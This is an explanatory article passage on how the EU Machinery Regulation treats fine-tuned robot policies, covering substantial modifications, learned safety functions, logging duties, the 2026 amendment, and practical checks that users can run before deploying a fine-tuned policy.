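
The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires member states to send the European Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls", but only every five years and by category of machine. The first deadline was July 2025 and the next is in 2030, and a robot may go through dozens of policy updates in that time.

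### When fine-tuning makes the user a manufacturer

The same regulation sets the requirements for changing a machine already in use. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. The directive gave companies little guidance on which changes required a new safety assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

The new law defines a "substantial modification", and changes to software can qualify. Three conditions must hold:

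- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a factory fine-tunes a sponge-packing arm to pack knives, which its manufacturer never planned for. The knives are a new hazard. The change is a substantial modification if the factory has to install a light barrier and connect it to the arm's safety controller. If an existing fence keeps everyone out of reach and no other protection is necessary, the change is not a substantial modification, even if fine-tuning changed every weight in the network.

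The legal test therefore depends on what protection the robot needs after the change, not on how much its behavior has changed. A policy that no longer keeps its distance from the table might not need a new assessment if it endangers only the table. But the factory can't know whether it needs one until it has reviewed the risks again.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. The factory would have to repeat the conformity assessment for the part of the system that the change affects, to show that this part meets the safety requirements. It would also have to declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies. People who modify their own robots for private use are exempt.

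Importers and distributors face a stricter rule, under which they become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance. A dealer who fine-tunes a humanoid before selling it could therefore need a new assessment for a change that would not count as substantial if the customer made it.

If the manufacturer sells a robot for customers to fine-tune, it arguably foresaw the change and has to do more of the work. Its risk assessment must cover hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour". This is hard for a general-purpose VLA, since customers can train it on tasks the manufacturer hasn't thought of.

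The regulation's research exemption covers only machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A commercial arm like the UR5e probably doesn't qualify just because it is in a laboratory.

Manufacturers often show that they meet such requirements by following a technical standard. A new edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application, including the tools, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. Fine-tuning an arm's policy for a new task can leave the hardware covered by Part 1 unchanged and still change most of what an engineer has to consider under Part 2. Under the EU regulation, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if it is a harmonised European standard whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal.

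### Rules for safety functions that learn

The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function itself. Manufacturers may not certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" on their own, and must involve an independent assessor, known as a notified body. The same applies to learned safety systems built into a machine, though the assessor then examines only those systems.

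A safety critic that blocks dangerous actions and keeps learning on the robot would probably belong on this list. ATACOM, the filter that stopped π0's table collisions, uses fixed formulas, so it would not belong, even if its owner regularly fine-tuned the policy it filters. A critic that engineers retrain off the robot and then freeze is harder to classify, because the regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving".

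Policies trained like SafeVLA are another unclear case. The regulation defines a safety function as one meant to reduce a risk that would rise if the function failed. If a manufacturer relies on the policy's trained behavior to protect people, rather than on a separate filter or a fence, the whole policy could count as a safety function. That gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions separate from the policy.

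The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". For a legged robot that practices on the factory floor, as in SLowRL, the boundaries at which the recovery policy takes over should stay fixed while the policy being trained changes. A machine with self-evolving behavior must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

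The regulation requires records that could eventually help investigators. A machine must keep evidence of changes to its installed software. It must also keep a log of uploaded versions of its safety software for five years and, if its behavior is self-evolving, data on safety-related decisions for one year. The log and the decision data serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so they won't automatically improve public accident statistics. An ordinary VLA may not count as safety software, in which case the log would not cover its versions.

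These rules are still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, amended both the EU's machinery regulation and its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, manufacturers of AI-enabled machinery should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

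The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, will instead move into the machinery rules. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says they should apply by August 2, 2028. Robots sold in 2027 will therefore fall under the new definition of a substantial modification more than a year before these reporting duties are due to apply.

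### What developers tell users who fine-tune

Hochedel and Lalonde followed advice from OpenVLA's developers, which is about making the robot work. The developers recommend recording demonstrations at 5 to 10 steps per second and removing steps in which the robot stands still, because these can teach the policy to freeze. Their standard fine-tuning script has no test on held-out data because, they say, accuracy on such data does not reliably predict success on the robot. That may be true, but without such a test a user sees only the training scores, which were perfect in Montreal.

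*H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, an online description of a downloadable policy for the H2 humanoid, offers one file for further training and warns: "Simulation only. Never validated on hardware or in a second simulator." Anyone who fine-tunes the policy for a real robot has no record of the original behaving safely on hardware to compare the result with.

The same description has to explain that one file with "g1" in its name controls the H2, not Unitree's smaller G1. The label comes from a software component that developers first built around the G1. A user who picks files by name could easily try to run a policy on the wrong robot.

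Users can run a simple check themselves by saving a set of camera images and instructions with the original policy's actions before fine-tuning, then running the same inputs through the new version with the motors off. This is how Hochedel and Lalonde noticed that their model had changed. For safety, comparing margins is better than comparing actions, because near a table even a small change in action can cause a collision. If the constraint is written as $g(x)\le0$, an engineer can calculate where each version's action would take the robot and flag every input for which the new version moves $g$ closer to zero or above it. The check covers only the next action or chunk, so it would miss slow drift like OpenVLA-OFT's, which appears only when the robot or a simulator carries out the whole task.
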